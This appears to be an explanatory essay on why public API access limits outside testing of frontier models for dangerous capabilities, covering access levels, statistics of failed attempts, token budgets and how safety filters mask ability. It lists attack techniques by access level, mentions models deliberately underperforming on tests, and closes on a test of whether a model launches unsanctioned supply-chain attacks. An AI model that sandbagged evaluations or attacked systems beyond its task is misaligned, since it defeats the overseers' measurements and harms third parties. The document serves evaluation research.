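# Limits of assessing frontier model hazards with only public API access

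## What a public API lets an outside evaluator do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, which respond to text with text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A public API is open to any customer the company accepts. Governments and researchers want to know whether these models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could do serious damage while acting on their own. Developers test for such abilities before release, as do a few outside organisations under special arrangements. Most academic researchers have no such arrangement, but they can pay to use the model after its release, as any customer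 does, or study a different model whose files its developer has published.

The software between a paying customer's script and the model affects what the customer can measure, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

### The path of one request

The script first assembles a request containing the name of a model, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the question and a few settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the flagship model it released in September 2026, lists a "reasoning effort" setting with five values from low to max. The researcher chooses every part of the request and can record it.

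The request counts against the customer's rate limits, and safety classifiers on the company's servers check it for forbidden subject matter. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the script receives an ordinary, successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The researcher learns that a filter fired and roughly in what field, but not how borderline the request was or what the model would have written.

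A request that passes reaches the model, which handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ation". The model uses its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to assign a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats. Customers of the newest models see the output tokens but little of the arithmetic behind them.

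Classifiers also check the reply as it streams and can cut it off partway. The script receives the text that gets through, along with token counts and the name of the model that answered. Evaluators need that name because a customer can ask Anthropic to pass refused requests to another model, and later turns of the same conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. A script that ignores the name would credit Claude Fable 5 with answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Checks can also continue after the reply. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company runs separate checks on GPT-6 Astra's agent work that can stop a conversation for review.

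So the researcher controls the input and reads the output, but sees very little of what happens in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between a model and a system. The model is the trained network with its weights, and the system also includes the interface, safety filters and the rest of the deployment. Testing through the API measures the system, so someone who then writes "GPT-6 Astra solved 40% of the tasks" is attributing the system's result to the model.

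The model name in the request can also mislead. It may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or to an alias, which the company can move to a newer version. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias, and OpenAI pointed it at a new version in August, October and November 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that every model name since the Claude 4.6 generation, dated or not, refers to a fixed snapshot. Because an undated name can be either, the customer has to rely on what the company says about it.

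### Ability, inclination and permission

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause large-scale harm or help a person cause it. The test itself can be harmless. For example, a researcher might set up a web server on an isolated machine, plant a known flaw in it, and hide a string of random characters behind the flaw. The researcher gives the model the goal, a command line, and a scaffold, which is software that lets it try repeatedly. The model succeeds if it returns the string. The task requires the same skill as a real break-in of that difficulty.

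In a hypothetical test, an evaluator runs a task forty times through a public API. A filter stops twenty runs, the model declines in four, and it makes an attempt in the other sixteen, finding the string in six. Its success rate is 15% if all runs are counted, 30% if the filtered runs are excluded, and 37.5% if only its attempts are counted.

The deployed product's success rate is six in forty, or 15%, at least for this prompt and this account. That is too low as an estimate of what the model can do, because twenty-four of the runs produced no completed attempt to judge. Excluding those runs gives six in sixteen, or 37.5%, which is also unreliable. A filter that reacts to working attack code will tend to stop the runs that were going well, and the researcher cannot see what it blocked to check.

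The researcher can learn little from either figure about what the model tends to do. That would need a different test, such as giving the model a routine maintenance job on the same server and checking whether it breaks in without being asked. Hurel and colleagues separate these questions into capability, safeguard and propensity assessments, and define a capability assessment as an assessment of the model before safety measures are applied. They also list a fourth kind, human uplift studies, which examine how malicious people could use a model for real harmful tasks.

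Outside tests run through a public API can easily fail to distinguish whether a model is unable to do a task, refuses to do it, or is not allowed to do it, because the model can score zero in all three cases.

### Degrees of access

To distinguish between the answers, an evaluator needs deeper access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator chooses inputs and studies outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers everything: the weights, the activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input), the gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further.

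Casper and colleagues add two terms of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator with de facto white-box access can run any procedure on the model through an intermediary but cannot take a copy of the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system: documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. They also match each kind of access to the techniques it allows, with token probabilities as the typical grey-box case.

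| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Manual attacks (hand-written prompts) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Transfer-based attacks (developed on another model) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-free attacks (automated search using outputs) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
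| Attacks guided by token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-based attacks | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid attacks (gradients plus other search) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Latent-space attacks (changes to internal activations) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mechanistic interpretability (study of internal workings) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
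| Review of development methods | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Review of training data | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Tests that complement the developer's own | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Use of source code | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

A black-box tester gets four of the grid's fifteen rows. That count is only a rough guide, since the rows are not equally important and a good test set may reveal more than a poorly designed gradient attack. The categories of access are also less distinct than the grid suggests. Some companies have at times sold token probabilities and fine-tuning through their public APIs, which gave customers limited grey-box access. That has changed at the top of the market. GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's changelog, and OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it, so customers can test it only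 with black-box access.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary to define three levels, each of which combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator can query the model before release, as well as versions from different points in training. The evaluator also gets a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can read the model's raw reasoning and turn off the input and output classifiers. The company supplies the system prompt, a list of its safeguards with figures on how well they perform, and statements about its internal results. The evaluator has at least twenty business days.

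AL2 also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data without filters, control sampling, and see token probabilities and the classifiers' responses. It includes a detailed account of how the company ran its own evaluations. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. AL3 gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its activations and gradients and fine-tuning toward any objective they specify, along with the classifiers themselves and full internal reports, for more than twenty business days.

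A public API falls short of AL1 in nearly every respect. Customers can query only the released version, which has refusal training and active classifiers. Charnock and colleagues classify this as "no external access before deployment". They think such evaluators cannot reliably assess a model, because the safeguards can hide its full abilities and rate limits may prevent enough runs for statistically sound results. These evaluators also can't discover anything about the model until it is already public.

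Hurel and colleagues agree with the other paper about what customers can do, but they define the labels AL1 to AL3 differently. They put raw reasoning in AL2, and their AL1 requires little more than final outputs, refusal patterns and basic documentation, which a public API comes close to providing.

### Who has more, and why academics usually do not

Developers have the most access because they hold the weights, followed by some government bodies. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed thirty models between 2023 and 2025, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated models before release and has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Some specialist organisations also work with the companies. METR measures how far AI can carry out substantial tasks, Apollo Research looks for covert pursuit of unintended goals, and Irregular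 concentrates on cybersecurity. Even these organisations get patchy access that often lasts only days. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Academic researchers tend to have less access to models than researchers in industry. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers in April 2023 and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. Researchers used their own organisation's models in 26 of the 37 industry papers, but in only one of the 18 academic papers. Of the other academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API and two used several kinds of access. The sample is small and ageing, and it leans towards industry because it began with the publications of five AI companies and laboratories. However, the accompanying interviews also suggest that access limits academic research.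 Seven of twelve researchers, all with academic posts, said that access often decided which projects they took on.

Companies have serious reasons for limiting access. Evaluators with token probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, which is a trade secret. A helpful-only model would help a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept these concerns but argue that companies could manage the risks with controlled interfaces, contracts and audit trails. Hurel and colleagues add that nobody has settled which kind of test justifies which kind of access, and that developers have responded to the uncertainty with caution. Google supported their project and AI company staff took part in its workshops, so the companies' concerns were well represented. A university group that wants more than a customer's access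 therefore has no agreed standard to cite if a company refuses.

Some models are not available through the public API. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model it trained for security work, and offers the biology model GPT-6 Rosalind only to approved organisations. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity, by invitation. Ordinary customers cannot prompt these models, which are for the fields where people worry most about dangerous capabilities.

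### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a good case for black-box testing. They consider what an auditor would learn from the training data, the training procedure or the untrained architecture. Any of these can produce models that behave quite differently, so the auditor needs access to the finished model to learn how it behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Having the weights would be like also being able to examine every part, but the crash alone already provides definite information about that car.

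An auditor can run the same test on models of different designs, so they can compare the models and need not start again when a developer changes the architecture. Queries cost little compared with a hiring audit that sends hundreds of applications to real managers, and an auditor can test invented situations that have not yet come up. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also thought that plenty of useful evaluation needed only inputs and outputs. Without an API, academics may have no way to study abilities that appear only in the largest models.

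Each of these points needs qualifying when access is through a public API. Cen and Alur value black-box tests partly because auditors can run them before deployment, but API customers can't. The API is a product people use, but it differs from the ChatGPT app. OpenAI has a separate model name for whatever ChatGPT currently runs, and recommends other models to developers who build on the API. Anyone can repeat a test in principle, provided that the same snapshot is still on sale and they can afford it. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that statistically significant results could get "pretty expensive". Cen and Alur also go too far when they call black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without repairing the underlying flaw.

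More fundamentally, Cen and Alur have a different kind of audit in mind. Their running example is a New York City law on automated hiring tools, where the auditor wants to know how a tool treats applicants. If the deployed tool treats them fairly, it meets most of the law's requirements. An evaluator can conclude much less about a dangerous capability from good behaviour in the deployed product. The filter that stopped twenty of the forty runs may fail against a better-worded request next month, and the hazard then depends on how many of those twenty runs the model would have completed.

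## Why failed attempts do not show that a model lacks a capability

Even if no filter had interfered with those forty runs, and the model had tried and failed to find the hidden string in every one, the failures would not show that it can't do the task. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a two in three chance of failing forty times in a row. A single success would have been more informative than all forty failures, because it would have shown that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

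A success shows a capability only if it is real. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, though not a long random string, and a faulty grader can accept a wrong answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five separate runs. Later failures don't cancel a success that passes checks like these. They only put an upper limit on how often the model succeeds with the prompts, tools and budget the evaluator used. A low score is therefore a lower bound on ability. An evaluator who treats it as the ability itself will probably get what Charnock and colleagues call a false negative, where the evaluation misses a dangerous capability the model has.

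### How much a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 failures the bound is 1%, which means that a model with a success rate above 1% would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 1%.

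Success rates below the bound remain possible, and they can matter. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of failing all 300 attempts, but a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. An evaluator could honestly report zero successes for a model that a more persistent attacker would find useful.

How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on the task. Someone attacking a server can automate the attempts and see immediately which one worked, but someone following instructions for a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a single answer was right, so a 0.5% success rate is close to useless to them.

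Evaluators measure the value of repetition with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one task with a constant success rate it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An evaluator with c successes in n runs can estimate it by counting the groups of k runs that contain no success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The hypothetical model that found the string in six of its sixteen completed attempts has a pass@1 of 37.5% and a pass@3 of 79%. With no successes, the formula gives zero for every k, even though 300 failures are compatible with a pass@1,000 of almost 100%. A reported zero therefore needs the 3/n bound next to it.

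Only genuine attempts count towards n. Runs that a filter stopped, or that the model refused, don't tighten the bound at all.

### The bound applies to one setup

The 3/n rule treats p as a fixed number, but p depends on the model, prompt, scaffold and budget. Three hundred failed runs of a badly worded prompt therefore don't rule out success with a better one. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box results depend on how evaluators design their inputs, and that there are far too many possible inputs to cover. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case evaluators may need to train it further to find out what it can do.

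Budget is the easiest of these to measure. Agents use tokens for every command and every line of reasoning, and evaluators normally cap the total. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator could have run those models a thousand times at 10 million tokens, seen every run fail, and calculated an upper bound of 0.3% on their success rate. The bound would have been correct at that budget, but it would not have shown whether the models could complete the attack with 30 million tokens.

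A cap on tokens tends to cut off the worrying tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but runs out on long ones. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on cybersecurity and software engineering.

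The token budget has a large effect on headline figures. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it is partly extrapolated, as AISI gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours.

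A test with a small token budget can show that a model has a capability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Failure under such a cap is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

### Controlled measurements

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much test conditions matter. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. The models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they received only an acknowledgement of the submission.

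The table gives average gains in percentage points. The gains overlap, so adding them across a row would be a mistake.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting answers | Gain from splitting one long run into ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
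| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The FrontierMath sample had twelve problems, so 11.7 points is less than a problem and a half. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on these benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and an academic group paying its own bills may well be working in that range.

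The resubmission figures need more careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its answers is correct. A model that submits twelve answers to an exam question without knowing which is right is not much help to a user. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer makes more sense for exploits, because an attacker can test each one.

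The last column compares pass@10 with pass@1 at the same total budget. Ten short attempts did much better than one long attempt on the exam and clinical questions, but only slightly better on the mathematics. For the newest models, splitting the budget sometimes lowered the score. Evaluators therefore can't rely on always using one long run or always using many short ones.

Dangerous-capability testing resembles AISI's 71 cyber tasks, on which each of ten models was still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier work with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for one generation may be too small for the next.

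The evidence on scaffolds is weaker. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither company's own coding tool, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or Codex with GPT-5, outperformed METR's default scaffolds. One of those defaults just has the model act, look at the result and act again. This is encouraging for outsiders with modest engineering resources, but it covers only two models and one kind of measurement. METR also has years of practice at building scaffolds, so a first attempt by a university group may not do as well.

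### The Erdős problems

A recent mathematics benchmark shows how much a model's results can change when evaluators spend more. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so successes are about as well verified as they can be.

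Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. By the 3/n rule, zero out of 68 is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 4%, which is higher than Astra's score of 3%. Even under identical conditions, then, the four zeros are weak evidence about how those models compare with Astra.

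The researchers also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent configurations. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might never have found them. Luck probably played a part too, since three attempts at problem 548 would all fail 30% of the time if Astra had a one in three chance on each. The extra attempts varied in both budget and configuration, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

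Astra solved Problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom disallowed the solution because its actual cost was $405, which was $105 over the limit. The software had undercounted the cost because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so it used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Disallowing the solution was right for a fair comparison between models, but the extra $105 is hardly a reason to ignore a valid disproof when assessing what Astra can do.

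Astra failed all 172 completed attempts at another 56 conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. The exact version of the bound still allows a success rate of up to 78% on a problem after two failures, and up to 45% after five. Some of these problems may be far beyond Astra, but there are too few attempts so far to distinguish them from problems it would solve one time in four.

The test also requires models to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier Erdős problem whose AI-generated solution took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI sensibly describes Astra's result as applying "in this scaffold, at this budget". By October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's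 web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least a dozen of the problems Astra failed to solve were therefore solvable, although this total does not measure Astra's own ability.

### What outsiders can afford

Individual runs can be cheap, but repeating them is expensive. AISI reports an average cost of around $10 per run at its limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. At $10 a run, 300 attempts on one task cost $3,000, and 300 attempts on each of 71 tasks cost $213,000. Five attempts on each would cost only $3,550, but a task that failed all five times could still have a success rate of 45%. On the Erdős problems, nearly every failed attempt uses the full $300, so the 300 attempts needed to bound the success rate on a single conjecture at 1% would cost $90,000.

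The rate limits that Charnock and colleagues warn about can make repetition slow as well as expensive. Running one task 300 times with one prompt and one model, at 50 million tokens per run, would use 15 billion tokens. If an account could process a million tokens a minute, and all of them counted against its limit, the runs would take more than ten days without interruption.

An academic group can usually afford either many short attempts or a few long ones. Many short attempts give a tight bound on the success rate, but for a setup that may be too weak to succeed. A few long attempts test the model realistically but leave the bound very loose. For a difficult cyber task, I generally expect the long attempts to be more informative, because repeating an attempt doesn't help if its budget is smaller than the task requires.

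### Getting more out of failures

The simplest remedy is to report the effort behind a result. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a failure was due to a weak model or a constrained test. Evaluators should also report the prompts, the scaffold and the number of completed attempts. Reporting these details doesn't make the test stronger, and it helps only if readers have some idea of how much effort a real attacker would make.

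A budget curve plots the success rate against the tokens used. Evaluators can produce the whole curve from one set of long runs if they record how many tokens each success took, then calculate what the score would have been with any earlier cutoff. This assumes that a model with a small budget would behave as it does at the start of a longer run, which may be wrong if the model has access to its remaining budget and adjusts its approach to fit.

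If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score clearly understates the model's capability. A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, but they caution that a different scaffold might make the curve rise again. On The Last Ones, a curve of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens. AISI also scores that task by 32 intermediate steps, which can reveal progress long before a model finishes. AISI says it is still an open question whether runs with small token budgets can predict the results of larger ones more generally.

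Evaluators can also add a safety margin to cover abilities that later improvements might unlock. METR (2024) proposed such a margin and used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large the gains could be. Setting the margin this way assumes that future gains will resemble past ones, and both models are now very old.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take a more ambitious approach and measure how close each failure came to being a success. They start with a query, such as a request for instructions for making chlorine gas, and estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer contains the harmful content. Many queries that seem to fail have a small probability above zero. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that among the highest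 scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The parameters a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the sample. Solving S(ψ) = 1/n for ψ then gives the score that about one query in n should exceed, which is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

The team tested this on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is a useful improvement, but the remaining underestimates still make the forecast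 an uncomfortable basis for declaring a model safe.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people will later send. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt breaks that assumption. The sample must also be large enough to show how the extreme scores behave, and a line fitted through ten points is sensitive to which queries were sampled.

Jones and colleagues mostly calculated their tiny probabilities from the model's token probabilities, which the public API for GPT-6 Astra does not return. Without them, a researcher has to sample answers and count the successes. A query that works once in 10,000 tries takes 10,000 samples on average to produce one success, and the method needs ten such estimates to draw its line. If every sample fails, the estimated probability is zero and the score is minus infinity, so the researcher cannot draw a line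 to extend.

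## Safeguards that stand between the evaluator and the model

A failed run is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model made a real attempt. On a public API, the company's safeguards can stop a large share of the runs in a dangerous-capability test, and some do so without leaving a trace in the data.

### The layers and the signs they leave

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. Because the change is in the weights, customers can't turn it off. The API returns these refusals as ordinary text, like any other answer, so researchers have to find them by reading the transcripts or having another model sort them. A flat "I can't help with that" is easy to sort, but it is much harder to sort a response that agrees to help and then gives a general account without the important details, because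 a model that doesn't know those details would write much the same thing.

Input and output classifiers are separate models that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. Anthropic's API reports classifier blocks with their own stop reason, so a script can count them. A script that checks only for errors will pass the blocked or truncated reply to the grader, which will probably mark it as a wrong answer.

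With rerouting, a different and usually weaker model answers the flagged request. Customers can see this on Anthropic's API from the model name in the response. A provider could also switch models on its own servers and return the original name, leaving the customer little evidence of the change except a drop in quality.

Account-level checks look for patterns across many requests. A customer will notice if OpenAI stops a conversation for review, but is less likely to notice a flag on the account until it leads to something drastic such as a ban. If a company filtered flagged accounts more strictly, run 200 of an experiment would face a stricter filter than run 1, and the researcher would see only that the model seemed to get worse or that blocks became more common.

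### How a filter can imitate a weak model

Suppose a model would succeed in a share s of its attempts, and safeguards block a share b of all runs, regardless of whether those runs would have succeeded. Then

observed success = (1 − b) × s

If a model would succeed on 60% of runs without safeguards, but safeguards block 90% of runs, its observed success rate is 0.1 × 60% = 6%. A model that succeeds on 6% of runs with none blocked gets the same score.

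Recording blocks makes these two models easy to tell apart. In 100 runs, both models succeed six times, but the first makes ten attempts and the second makes a hundred. Although ten attempts is a small sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate per attempt do not overlap. They run from 26% to 88% for the first model and from 2% to 13% for the second.

This depends on the filter blocking runs at random and on the researcher knowing about every block. The table shows what happens when one of those conditions fails, with six successes in 100 runs in every case.

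| Hypothetical case | Blocks the researcher can see | Success over all runs | Success over unblocked runs | Range if blocked runs could have gone either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% ability, 90 runs blocked at random | 90 | 6% | 60% | 6% to 96% |
| 6% ability, nothing blocked | 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 60% ability, filter blocks 54 of the 60 runs that would have succeeded and 10 of the 40 that would have failed | 64 | 6% | 17% | 6% to 70% |
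| 60% ability, 90 answers weakened at random without notice | 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In the third case, the filter blocks mostly working attacks, so most of the runs it lets through are failures. Dividing by the unblocked runs therefore gives 17%, far below the true 60%. The last column avoids this error by giving a range that requires no assumptions about the blocked runs. The lower end counts them all as failures, and the upper end counts them all as successes. For the forty-run test described earlier, in which a filter or a refusal ended twenty-four runs, the range is 15% to 75%, which is too wide to be very useful.

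The fourth case is worse because the researcher gets a single wrong number instead of a range. The researcher sees a hundred completed answers, six of them correct, and has no reason to suspect that the model could do better.

Silent rerouting has a similar effect. If a share r of requests goes to a weaker model, the observed rate is a mixture of the two:

observed success = (1 − r) × s(strong) + r × s(weak)

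If the model under test succeeds on 60% of requests, the fallback model succeeds on 5%, and a filter reroutes 80% of requests to the fallback, the measured success rate is 16%, which describes neither model. If each response is correctly labeled with the model that produced it, the researcher can score the two separately. This doesn't fully work for agents, because both models may have contributed to the same run. Discarding the mixed runs leaves only those that never triggered the filter, which may well be the least dangerous.

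Filters can also distort results on agent tasks, because the scaffold sends a new request after every command and each request can be blocked. If each request has a 2% chance of being blocked, and one block ends the run, a five-request task will finish without a block 90% of the time, but a hundred-request task only 13% of the time. A model that would otherwise succeed at 60% of both would score 54% on the short task and 8% on the long one. Evaluators also expect success to fall as tasks get longer when a model is reaching the limit of its ability, so an unrecorded filter could easily produce a convincing but false estimate of the model's time horizon.

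An API customer can partly tell whether a model fails a task because of safeguards or lack of ability by pairing the task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, such as repairing a flaw instead of exploiting it. If the model repairs nearly every flaw but exploits none, safeguards are a likely explanation, though not a proven one, because the two skills are related but not identical. Answers that a researcher obtains despite the safeguards may also understate what the model can do.

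### Testing with the safeguards off

Some outside testers with a contract avoid most of this because the company removes the safeguards for them. Charnock and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The company can switch off the external classifiers, which leaves the refusal training in place, or provide a helpful-only model, which lacks that training. Active classifiers would still block requests to the helpful-only model and its replies, so a tester may need both changes to see the model's full ability.

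A tester who runs the same tasks with and without safeguards learns b as well as s, and therefore how much protection the filters provide. If the classifiers recorded their verdicts for the tester without blocking anything, one set of runs would give both numbers and show whether the filter mostly stops attempts that would have succeeded. Vetted customers can sometimes get a product with fewer safeguards, but the remaining safeguards can cause the same confusion on a smaller scale.

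AISI's results on Zero Energy show how much a tester can see with the safeguards off. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints from AISI.

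Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do the task, but not that it always will, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

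In AISI's test on Zero Energy, a simulated hardened target, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists first among the test's caveats. The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks, and OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. If the safeguards work as OpenAI intends, a university group running the same test through the public API would record no successes for either model and would miss the difference between them.

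The test's other caveats are about how well the result applies to real companies. The network had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack. AISI turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. These are good reasons not to conclude that Astra could break into any well-defended company. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, if both models faced the same network.

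### What models try when nothing stops them

Turning off classifiers also lets testers study what a model is inclined to do. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A supply-chain attack targets software in order to reach the people who use it. The researchers gave each model a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They recorded whether the model would attack anyone outside the exercise. Other language models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no real system was at risk.

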